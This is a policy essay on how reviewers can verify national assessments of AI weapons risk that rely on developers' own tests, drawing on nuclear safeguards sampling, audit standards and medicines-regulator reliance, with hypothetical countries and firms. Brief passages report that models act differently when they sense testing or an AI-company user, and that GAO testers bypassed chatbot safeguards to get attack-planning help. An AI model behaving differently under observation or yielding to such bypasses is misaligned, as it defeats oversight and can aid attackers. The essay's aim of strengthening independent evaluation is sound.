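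The dispute over reliability ratings also applies to AI weapons tests. If governments accepted only tests that used unprotected models and full internal records, they would exclude most outside research and leave developers as the main source of acceptable evidence. Access to raw data can help settle such disputes, whichever side produced the data. When independent researchers published an animal study on glyphosate and cancer in 2025, BfR's response, *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer*, said that the study did not justify a new assessment, but that a detailed analysis would require the raw data.

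### How nuclear inspectors check an operator's accounts

Nuclear safeguards also rely on company records, but inspectors take their own measurements. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and their governments report these accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to verify them.

To keep the accounts, the operator takes the amount of material at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a new measurement of what is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement has error, so inspectors have to decide whether the gap is larger than ordinary error would explain.

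A safeguards manual by the IAEA (1982) describes how inspectors check a facility's measurements. The facility normally measures every item, such as a container of uranium, and inspectors measure some of the same items. They compare the two values for each item, so differences in how much the containers hold don't distort the comparison. Inspectors also add up the differences between the paired values across their sample, because small discrepancies in the same direction may reveal a problem that would be invisible in any single container.

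IAEA inspections are meant to deter cheating as well as detect it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the formal objective, which includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". According to Sokolski (2025), US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that no available procedure could prevent every diversion, and that the new agency would probably detect a diversion for military use only some time afterward.

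### Why 37 checks can be enough for 100 items

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they need to know how large a sample to take. They start from what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Suppose a store has 100 equal containers and a significant quantity would fill five of them. An operator who stole that much by emptying as few containers as possible would have to falsify the records of five.

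The number of containers to check is approximately

n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, d is the number falsified, and b is the chance of missing all the falsified items that the inspectors are prepared to accept.

If inspectors choose n of the N items at random, they have a 1 − n/N chance of missing any one falsified item. The chance that they miss all d falsified items is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

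If five of 100 containers are falsified and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all five, b^(1/d) is 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.631. The formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.631) = 36.9, so the inspectors need to check 37 containers.

The result is approximate because the five chances are not quite independent. If one falsified container is missed, there is one fewer unchecked place for the next. With 37 checks, the exact chance of missing all five is (63 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 9.3%. With 36 it would be 10.1%, just over the limit, so the exact method also requires 37. The IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency's formula never requires more than three extra checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

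The required sample depends heavily on how many items a cheat would have to falsify. These figures come from the same formula, rounded up:

| Items in the store | Falsified items | Accepted chance of missing them all | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 90 |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 37 |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 61 |
| 100 | 20 | 10% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 370 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 46 |

A small sample is enough to detect cheating that has to be widespread, but inspectors must check many more items when falsifying a single one is enough. If a cheat needs to falsify only five items, a store ten times as large requires ten times as many checks. If 5% of the items are false in both stores, the larger one requires only nine more checks.

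If five or more of the 100 containers were false, the inspectors would have had at least a 90% chance of finding one among the 37 they checked, provided the operator couldn't predict which ones they would choose. Thirty-seven clean results still don't prove that all 100 are sound. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* treats the number of containers a cheat would need to falsify, and so the number to check, as uncertain because real containers differ in how much they hold.

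The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise a falsified item when they measure it. An operator could try to avoid detection by taking a little material from each of many containers. Inspectors respond with increasingly precise methods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Simple checks reveal missing items. Weighing and radiation measurements can determine the amount of nuclear material to within about 1–10%, and laboratory analysis of small samples to within about 0.1–1%. If an operator removed 3% from each container, an instrument with a 5% error might miss the loss, but laboratory analysis would be much more likely to detect it.

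Precise methods take more effort, so inspectors use them on fewer items. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann show how to combine methods of different precision. They start with the basic formula, calculate the chance that the least precise instrument would miss a theft of a given size, and then work out how many items need a more accurate measurement to reduce that chance to an acceptable level.

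### What nuclear inspectors have that AI reviewers lack

The division of labour would suit AI quite well. Developers run far more tests than any government could repeat, and a reviewer could check a random sample of claims, much as an inspector checks containers. The developer would have to take care with every claim if it couldn't predict which ones the reviewer would pick.

A state that accepts safeguards gives nuclear inspectors a legal right to enter the facilities it declares, and a refusal is itself a warning to other states. An AI reviewer who wants to test a closed model, by contrast, usually has to ask the company. Even a legal right does not guarantee access. In October 2025, after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, Sokolski still listed as an open question whether Iran would give the IAEA full access to its declared sites.

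Inspectors also measure a definite physical quantity, the uranium in a container, so two competent teams should get nearly the same answer. They can use the results of earlier inspections to estimate how much the two sides' measurements normally differ. AI testers have no such record. Even OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology scores for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared directly, because the two organisations treated refusals differently. A test of whether a model gives "meaningful help" is even less like measuring a physical quantity. Models, unlike uranium, may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

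Even with full access, reviewers would need to apply the formula with care, because it assumes that a store's containers are interchangeable and that only the number of false ones matters. In a national assessment, one false claim about the best closed model could overturn a conclusion that ten false claims about older models might not change. If it were the only false claim among 100, a reviewer would have to check 90 claims to have a 90% chance of finding it.

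Sampling can also check only what a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it outside the facilities and materials it had reported. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity in states that agreed to them. A reviewer who samples the claims in an AI assessment would similarly miss any test that the developer never mentioned. An advance register like the EU's could help with this.

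## How should reviewers treat claims that only the developer has tested?

When a reviewer traces a claim in a national assessment to a developer's test of its own closed model, the reviewer usually has no other test to compare it with but still has to write something about the claim. No international body appears to have rules for this, but accountants and medicines regulators have rules for using other people's work, and reviewers could borrow from both.

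### Five ways to handle an unchecked claim

The easiest approach is to accept the claim and name its source, as in "According to Orrin, Orrin 3 scores 57% on virology troubleshooting." Every review should do at least this much. But people who quote the review may drop the attribution, and readers who know nothing about Orrin still can't tell whether to believe the figure.

A reviewer could instead give the claim less weight. In the earlier calculation, a pass on Orrin's test lowered the chance of serious uplift from 20% to 9.5%, assuming a dangerous model would pass 40% of the time. If the reviewer thinks Orrin's interest in a good result raises that figure to 70%, the same pass lowers the chance only to about 15.6%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between 40% and 70%, so two careful reviewers could treat the same claim quite differently.

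Reviewers should also discount a developer's claims by different amounts, depending on how much the developer benefits if people believe them. Orrin benefits much more if people believe that its safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests than if they believe that its model beats virologists, so the safeguards claim deserves more suspicion.

Reviewers may also have a technical reason to be suspicious of a developer's own tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a developer's own staff could see slightly safer behavior than outside users do.

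Marking the claim "not assessed" accurately describes what the reviewer did, but it discards information. Orrin's virology score is a warning, and a reader who sees "not assessed" beside it may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Questioning the developer can settle some doubts quickly. In Estmark's case, the reviewer could ask Orrin whether the harmful requests in its tests included jailbreaks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to data, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. The reviewer would still be relying on the developer's word, however, and a company that has refused a British parliamentary committee may not reply to a foreign reviewer.

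The last option is to have a capable third party repeat a sample of the tests. It is the only option that produces new evidence about the model, but it costs the most and usually requires the developer's consent.

A review could combine these approaches by naming the source of every claim, questioning the developer about the claims that matter most, and paying for a few repeat tests. Numerical discounts are better left to readers, who can choose their own assumptions.

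### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Accountants follow IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard, when they check something other than past financial statements. The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states that the information is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. The accountant must also warn readers that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

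Even limited assurance has to increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and an accountant who notices a possible error must investigate until they confirm it or conclude that it is unlikely to matter. A reviewer who only found the 57% in Orrin's model report would know that Estmark had copied the score correctly, but would probably not have reached even limited assurance that the score is right.

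The standard also sets out what to do when the evidence is bad or missing:

| Conclusion | When an accountant gives it |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | There is enough evidence and no material error |
| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence matters, but its effects are contained; the accountant approves everything "except for" that part |
| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the information as a whole is wrong |
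| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the accountant gives no conclusion |

An accountant who can't get enough evidence may also withdraw from the job, if the law allows it.

Estmark's assessment has both kinds of problem. Claim 4, about the foreign institute, lacks evidence. Claim 2 contains an error, because the volunteers in the trial used Orrin 2, not Orrin 3. A reviewer should describe both problems, as an accountant must, since Estmark can correct the error by itself but needs someone else's help to supply the missing evidence.

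The gaps also affect claim 8, that the overall risk is low. Without usable evidence on how much the best closed models would help an attacker, an "except for" opinion would be too mild, because the exception covers most of what the judgement is about. The reviewer should decline to give an opinion on claim 8. The review would need to explain that this does not mean the risk is high, because a newspaper could easily report the lack of an opinion as a failed inspection.

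The most useful auditing practice for AI reviewers to adopt may be the written representation. Auditors ask the organisation to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. They then consider whether the statement fits the other evidence and whether the person who signed it was in a position to know. If the organisation refuses, they have to reconsider how far to trust its other statements.

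A reviewer could ask Orrin to sign a statement that it ran no other uplift trial with a less reassuring result. A dishonest company might sign anyway, but signing a false statement is riskier than keeping quiet about a test. Orrin also has less reason to cooperate than an audited company does, because it is not the reviewer's client.

The larger obstacle is that an accountant needs criteria to judge a statement against. A virology score has them because the number of questions and the scoring rule are known, but a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice" has none. Krywko adds that nobody has yet set a standard for a rigorous AI audit. For now, audit language suits claims about particular tests much better than claims about thresholds.

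### How small medicines regulators rely on larger ones

*WHO Good Reliance Practices* (Azatyan, 2020) reports that about a third of the world's medicines regulators have limited capacity to do their core work. The World Health Organization lets them use reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment. Reliance "does not imply dependence" (WHO, 2021), because the regulator still makes its own decision and answers for it.

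The regulator should publish a list of the authorities it relies on and its criteria for choosing them. It should have staff who can interpret a foreign assessment for local use. Where possible, it should rely on the original assessment rather than on a third country's decision that was itself based on someone else's assessment. This would prevent a good deal of circular reporting.

Estmark fell well short of these conditions when it relied on the foreign institute. It cited a confidential summary, did not explain why it trusted the institute, and may never have seen the original work.

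WHO also requires the regulator to make sure the product is essentially the same as the one the other authority assessed. The manufacturer confirms this and reports anything it has learned since. A reviewer could ask AI developers for a similar confirmation that the model available in a country is the same version, with the same filters, as the one a foreign institute tested. The developer would have to renew this confirmation after every change to the filters, such as the one Anthropic made to Fable 5's.

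Some work remains local even when a country relies on a foreign assessment. Medicines regulators still check labels and consider whether foreign data apply to their own population. A ministry could similarly test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests in the national language, which the foreign institute may never have tried. This takes much less skill than running a full biology programme.

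Medical regulators have found ways to manage secrecy. Under one WHO procedure, regulators, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, receive unredacted assessment reports with the manufacturer's consent and are expected to decide within 90 days. No such arrangement appears to exist for the reports of AISI or CAISI. The law may not always prevent such sharing, though. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points to a provision that lets EU regulators share information about AI incidents with their American counterparts.

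The analogy is weaker for the company's motives. A medicine manufacturer agrees to share a report because it wants permission to sell in another country. Most AI developers can already sell there without permission, so they gain little by agreeing to share.

These rules also don't justify relying on the developer itself. WHO expects regulators to work independently of the companies they regulate. A ministry might argue that a model report qualifies because the definition of reliance includes "any other authoritative information", but it would be odd for an independent regulator to treat a company's assessment of its own product as authoritative.

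### Four ratings a review could use

Audit opinions take some training to read. A review for ministers and the public could use plainer words for each claim:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checked by the state | The state tested the claim itself or commissioned someone who did |
| Checked by another state | Another government tested it, and has told the reviewer when, on which version and with what access |
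| Developer only | The evidence comes from the developer or someone it paid, and nobody else has tested the claim |
| Not traceable | The reviewer can't connect the claim, as written, to evidence that supports it |

For Estmark's eight claims, the results would be as follows:

| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orrin 3's virology score | Developer only | Nobody repeated Orrin's test |
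| 2. No help to novices in the laboratory | Not traceable | The trial used an older model |
| 3. Safeguards stop 99% of requests | Developer only | Orrin wrote the requests and ran the test |
| 4. Foreign institute found no serious weakness | Not traceable | The institute won't say whether it attacked the safeguards itself |
| 5. Pell 2 is worse than local experts | Checked by the state | Estmark tested it and a university repeated the test |
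| 6. DNA suppliers screen their orders | Checked by the state | Inspectors placed trial orders |
| 7. No capable and willing domestic group | Checked by the state, evidence withheld | The reviewer saw one paragraph |
| 8. Overall risk is low | No rating; the reviewer gives no opinion | It depends on the other seven |

The two worst ratings would be the easiest to improve. Claim 2 becomes "developer only" once Estmark names the right model, and Claim 4 becomes "checked by another state" if the institute confirms that it ran its own attacks.

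The rating for claim 7 needed the added phrase "evidence withheld" because a rating shows who did the work, not how good it was. Without the phrase, an intelligence service's private judgement would look as solid as a test that anyone can rerun. A state could also get the rating "checked by the state" by running a very easy test, so the reviewer should see the method before giving that rating.

The existing ratings also have no obvious place for nonprofit testers. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, found a serious problem and published its own report. Rating that work "developer only" would be unfair, but a fifth rating for outside testers would also cover every contractor a developer hires. Reviewers should probably have the fifth rating but be required to record who paid, who had access to the raw results and who controlled publication.

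#### Would the ratings punish poor countries?

A government without a laboratory will end up with more "developer only" ratings than Britain or the United States, and may reasonably resent it. Reviewers can partly address this by rating claims, never countries. In September 2026 even Britain would have had to rate most claims about Mythos 5.1 "developer only", because Anthropic had not let AISI test it before release. WHO similarly recommends reliance to rich and poor regulators alike, and does not consider it a lesser form of oversight.

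This won't stop journalists from adding up the ratings and publishing a league table. Poor countries would benefit more from a way to improve their ratings. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines jointly under ZAZIBONA, and small Caribbean states share a regional system. A similar group could test open-weight models and negotiate with the large institutes for confirmation of their results on closed models.

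#### Would honest states look worse than silent ones?

Suppose Estmark's neighbour publishes only one sentence, "AI does not significantly increase the biological threat to our country", and cites no sources. The neighbour would receive one "not traceable" rating, while Estmark, which published a full register, has two. Any government that noticed this would publish less next time.

Reviewers can reduce the incentive by asking every state the same questions and recording "no evidence given" wherever a state does not answer. The questions would include how capable the best available models are, whether their safeguards work, who might misuse them and what would stop those people. The neighbour would then have "no evidence given" for every question, beside Estmark's mixed results. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement supports this principle because it includes omissions.

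A country could still refuse to take part, and no rating system can prevent that. But reviewers can at least avoid rating a country better for refusing than for taking part.

### What it would cost to check a sample

Suppose an assessment contains 40 claims and four are wrong. The formula that nuclear inspectors use gives 17.5 checks for a 90% chance of catching at least one wrong claim, so the reviewer would check 18. With 18 checks, the exact chance of missing all four is (22 × 21 × 20 × 19) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 8.0%. Seventeen would just be enough, since the chance of missing all four would be 9.7%. If only one claim is wrong, the reviewer needs to check 36.

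On average, 18 checks would find 1.8 of the four errors and miss about two. A reviewer who finds one should therefore look further, as the rule for limited assurance requires, and not just correct it.

The time needed depends on what counts as a check. If tracing a claim to its source takes a reviewer two working days, which is only a guess, 18 claims take about seven weeks. Tracing would catch the wrong model in Estmark's claim 2, but not a mistake in Orrin's test. Someone would have to repeat the test to catch that, and a reviewer may not be able to arrange it.

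If ten of the 40 claims depend on tests of closed models, a random sample of 18 would include four or five of them. If developers refuse to allow five repeat tests, the reviewer completes only 13 checks, and the chance of finding an error falls from 92% to about 81%. The 81% figure holds only if errors are no more common among the refused claims than among the others. If all four wrong claims are about closed models and developers refuse every repeat test, the reviewer has no chance of finding an error.

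Where developers do agree, Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic outside audit gives a rough idea of the price. At that rate, auditing four companies would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Repeating a few tests should be cheaper than auditing a company's whole safety practice, but this is still a lot for a small country to spend on checking one document.

States can share the cost of repeat tests because their assessments will overlap. If ten governments cite the same Orrin result, one repeat test checks all ten claims. Reviewers should therefore sample from the distinct results behind the assessments, not from each country's claims. They should check every result that a conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest.

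### Who should do the checking?

#### Governments, by law

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the US government receive confidential quarterly disclosures about how far developers have automated AI research. ARI also wants the government to set mandatory safety standards, and wants advanced models evaluated before public release. It argues that without outside assurance, the minimum level of safety rests on "developer-made promises".

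That fairly describes a "developer only" claim, and compulsory testing would be the most direct remedy. But it might not help a foreign reviewer much. If American officials tested every model but classified the weapons results, other countries could cite only the fact that a test had taken place, and some of their claims would go from "developer only" to "not traceable".

OpenAI's own blueprint also calls for federal institutions that can evaluate advanced systems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, depend on unstated prerequisites. The same problem applies to compulsory testing generally, because a legal duty to test achieves little if nobody has the staff or an agreed method. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (March 2025) had already argued for a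 permanent government testing body that companies could use voluntarily, which would at least build that capacity.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law leaves companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The researchers support the approach but think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, because otherwise it would have to take most of those claims on trust.

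*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty requiring audits of companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Reviewers with that power would rarely have to rely on claims that only the developer has tested. But the institutes would first need guaranteed access, which even Britain's institute doesn't have at present.

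#### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, who could build the necessary expertise faster than most governments. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a plan for embedded evaluators under which Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

The security exception could cover much of the weapons evidence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction decisions would be political and commercial, not technical, and called embedding auditors among staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

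There may also be too few people for the job. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Experts also move between auditors and developers. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly supervise the private organisations that audit device manufacturers, and one audit satisfies all five. A similar program for AI would give small states a result they could cite and make auditors answerable to governments for the quality of their work. Developers would have to take part, but they do not yet have an incentive equivalent to the device makers' main one, access to five markets.

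#### When states won't share

Reviewers may have less access to models in future. Keegan McBride saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI as the start of a trend, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to a model altogether. The order followed a report by Amazon's researchers, and War on the Rocks, a national security publication, noted in July that it was still unclear whether third parties had validated the findings. A government in a hurry may act on a company's word even if it has its own testing centre.

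The later reversal on AISI's access weakens the pessimists' case, but the review process should still work if they are right. In that case, few new closed models would count as "checked by another state", and reviewers would have to rely more on questions to developers, signed statements and tests of open-weight models.

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects detailed knowledge of how hostile groups try to use AI to remain behind "highly classified walls". Hersman wants better channels between the US government and AI companies, because none are established for biological risks. Those channels could improve developers' tests by making them more like real threats, but they would also make the tests harder for foreigners to examine.

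Some governments will object to outside ratings on grounds of sovereignty. They have raised the same objection to reliance in medical device regulation, where regulators use one another's assessments to save scarce resources (IMDRF, 2026). APACMed (2026), an industry association that benefits from faster approvals, reports that governments fear losing authority even though the rules leave the final decision to them. Reviewers of AI assessments could offer the same assurance by rating a state's evidence but not its policy, and by letting the state publish a reply beside any rating it disputed.

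#### Rival powers

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly start from the rivalry between the United States and China and argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint in developing advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they describe a system in which states would constrain development, then verify and report compliance, with independent audits.

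This order helps auditors because once states have agreed on a limit, an auditor can check whether a company exceeded it. That question is more definite than whether a national assessment correctly rates the risk as low. A "developer only" rating would also be unacceptable under such a deal, because neither country would trust the other's companies to report on themselves.

A deal between the US and China would be hard to reach. Lewis doubts that the two governments share enough fear to negotiate, and nobody can yet carry out an audit that rivals could rely on. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, though they also examine its limits. A review of national assessments could start without a deal and would give inspectors some practice in case one came.

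#### The danger of relying on two institutes

If most countries follow the medicines model, they will rely on AISI and CAISI, since few other public bodies have shown that they can test the best closed models for weapons risks. Thirty governments could then write "checked by another state" beside the same AISI result. This would be better than all thirty relying on the developer's result, but a mistake by AISI would mislead all of them. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related objection to Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies, which it sees as a closed group of states governing dangers that would extend beyond its borders.

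Vaccine regulators can draw on more national testing laboratories than AI reviewers can. By late 2020, the laboratory network that Azatyan describes had 22 full members, and importing countries could use their results instead of repeating the tests. Many of those laboratories exist because their countries make vaccines. Few countries make advanced AI models, so the same incentive won't lead 22 countries to set up AI institutes.

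In the meantime, the review should name the institute in every "checked by another state" rating and count its result once, however many governments cite it. For the few results that most affect the conclusions, reviewers could ask two institutes to test the same model with separately written questions. European and Swiss medicines regulators let experts from other countries observe and take part in their assessments. If AISI and CAISI did the same, some of the visiting experts could eventually run tests in their own countries.

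## Does reviewing state reports amount to reviewing company self-assessments?

A sceptic could object that a reviewer who reads a national assessment is really reading a developer's account of its own product, one step removed. The argument has four premises:

1. A government's judgement of AI weapons risk depends on claims about what models can do.
2. Those claims come from developers.
3. The government has not checked them.
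4. A review can't add evidence that the government's report lacks.

If all four premises hold, reviewing thirty national assessments amounts to reviewing a handful of model reports, but takes longer. The argument doesn't apply to a claim if even one premise is false of it, so its force depends largely on how many claims fit all four and how much the judgement relies on those claims.

### Facts that only the state knows

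Every national assessment needs some claims about models, but developers can contribute little to the rest. Orrin's staff don't know which violent groups Estmark's police are watching, who in the country can obtain a controlled pathogen, or how quickly its hospitals would recognise an unusual outbreak. Emergency response also affects how much harm an attack would do, even if it doesn't affect how likely one is. If two countries accepted the same Orrin result, the one with a single diagnostic laboratory and no stock of antibiotics could reasonably report the higher risk.

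The sceptic can fairly reply that the facts a state reports sometimes depend on company claims. For example, the judgement in Estmark's register that no domestic group could make a weapon may have been based partly on Orrin's trial.

A state's report on its own police, hospitals and inspectors is also a self-assessment. Most published national assessments of money laundering, for example, claim that the country's controls are working. Outsiders may find such claims harder to check than a developer's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security partly because governments often use unpublished instruments in those areas, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. Similarly, a reviewer who finds no plan for responding to an AI-assisted attack couldn't tell whether the plan is unpublished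 or doesn't exist.

### Testing without permission

A government may have had no way to test the newest closed models, but it could have tested open-weight ones, even if they are some months behind. It could also have tested the public versions of closed models, which anyone with an account can use.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced information that could help someone plan a conventional attack in less than 12 hours of testing. The testers triggered safeguards on every platform and got around them with common techniques.

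A foreign government could run similar tests, at the risk of losing its accounts. It would learn how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them, and results on conventional attacks are a poor guide to biological ones. GAO also identifies the products only as "Platform A" to "Platform D", so another country that cites the results can't say which product gave which result.

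### What did the state ask for?

Even when a state could not check a developer's claim, reviewers can examine how hard the state tried. They can ask what it requested, what the developer refused and what the state did next.

The European Union's attempts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos show what such a record might contain. In May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By 1 June, the company was preparing to let ENISA join its early-access programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The US export order came less than two weeks later. On 1 July, the European Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized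 in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing a Mythos model in September.

Outsiders could easily get this history wrong. On 17 June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared Mythos. Two weeks later, the Commission said that ENISA still had no effective access. In the meantime, an official elsewhere who relied on the commentary might have written that Europe was already checking the model.

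A record like this helps a reviewer judge the state much more than the model. Suppose Estmark and its neighbour both cite Orrin's figure that 99% of harmful requests were stopped. Estmark asked to see the requests, reported Orrin's refusal and left the figure out of its conclusion. The neighbour never asked and based its conclusion on the figure. The figure is equally weakly supported in both reports, but the reviewer has good reason to trust Estmark more on claims that nobody can trace.

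### Can a review add evidence?

By comparing state reports, a reviewer can learn things that no single report could show. For example, five states may each report that Orrin refused the same request, or two governments may have tested different versions of a model under one name.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several bodies that already monitor states, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. FATF's reviews are the closest precedent because its assessors start from a country's own assessment of its risks. FATF (2022) tells assessors in its methodology for the fifth round of reviews not to accept that assessment uncritically. They must name the other credible sources they used, preferably several, and check that the information is still current.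 If they find the assessment unreasonable, they try to reach a common understanding with the national authorities. If that fails, they explain the disagreement in their published report and use their own view of the risks for the rest of the review.

A review that follows these rules can add evidence, but it works less well if the officials know no more than the reviewer. Bank supervisors can usually inspect the banks, so they can answer an assessor's questions from their own knowledge. A health ministry that has only read Orrin's model report can't explain how Orrin chose its test questions. If a claim rests only on that report, the sceptic is right about it unless the reviewer can find another source.

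METR's work shows how much a reviewer can add with better access. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, early results from several unreleased tests, and non-public information from the company. A review can also change the document it examines. METR published its May review of Anthropic's section on automated research in original and updated versions, and expected the company to revise its public report in line with the updated version. But METR dealt directly with the developer, while a reviewer of state reports would usually have to go through a government first, which might have no answers to pass on.

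A more basic limit on comparing national reports is that states may use the same words differently. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a study of national money-laundering assessments by Ferwerda and Reuter, who found that countries defined important terms differently and so could learn little from one another. They also found little evidence that the assessments affected policy. If Estmark counts any time saved as "serious uplift" and its neighbour counts only help that gets a novice past an otherwise insurmountable obstacle, their reports could disagree even on identical evidence. States would have to agree on definitions before writing their reports.

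### Three imagined governments

#### One that copies

If Estmark published Orrin's model report word for word under a government crest, a reviewer would learn nothing about Orrin 3 that they couldn't have learned from the original. The sceptic's argument would then succeed completely, at least for the claims about models.

Copying the whole report is still safer than copying it selectively. Estmark's version would at least keep the model version, the test format and phrases such as "could not rule out". An official who condensed the report to two reassuring sentences would look more diligent but give the reviewer less information. If Estmark also names Orrin as the author, the reviewer can consult Orrin's report directly and spend the time saved on the national claims.

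#### One that reruns the test

Suppose Estmark gets access to Orrin 3, runs Orrin's own test and gets the same score. Estmark has then checked the score more thoroughly than the conclusion Orrin drew from it.

In the earlier calculation, 80 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones passed the developer's test, so 9.5% of the models that passed were dangerous. Now suppose 20 of the 80 passed because the developer set up the test badly or misreported the result, and the other 60 passed because its questions didn't detect the dangerous ability. A careful rerun of the same test would catch the 20. The other 60 and the 760 harmless models would pass again, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous would fall to 60 ÷ 820, or about 7.3%. A second, independent test would have lowered it to about 4.2%.

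The split between 20 and 60 is invented, and the value of the rerun depends on it. If bad questions explain all 80 passes, the rerun changes nothing. A state with enough access to repeat a test should therefore add some questions of its own.

#### The developer's home state

Suppose Orrin is based in a country called Varnia, which reports that the risk is low. Varnia's testers can examine a version of Orrin 3 without safeguards and read the company's internal records, and no other government has better evidence. But Orrin is also one of Varnia's largest exporters, and Varnia's army uses Orrin's models.

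This report is much closer to a state's assessment of its own industry than to a company's self-assessment, with better evidence and a new conflict of interest. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) report that Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its inspections to an elevator company's. He said that if a sign showed the owner of the house had done the inspection, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

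Varnia's interests could also lead it to overstate the danger. A warning that Orrin 3 is dangerous could justify keeping the model from rivals, or help the army to get it first. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a home state's alarming report goes against its own interest and must be honest. They would do better to consider Varnia's scores separately from its verdict, because Varnia would find it harder to fake scores on a test that outsiders had watched than to give a misleading risk rating such as "low".

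American testers have unusually good access to the leading closed models, and the US government has commercial and military interests in them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework for testing advanced American models in August. If the framework produces results that other states can read, many will rely on them. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result could decline to take part.

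### What a government's signature adds

A government's signature adds no evidence about a model, but it makes the government answerable for the claim. Unlike Orrin, Estmark's health minister has to explain the claim to Estmark's parliament, and another government can ask Estmark for a correction.

In a similar situation, international law treats conduct that would not otherwise count as a state's own as its act if, and only to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts it. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1980 about the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which militants had begun and Iran's leaders then endorsed.

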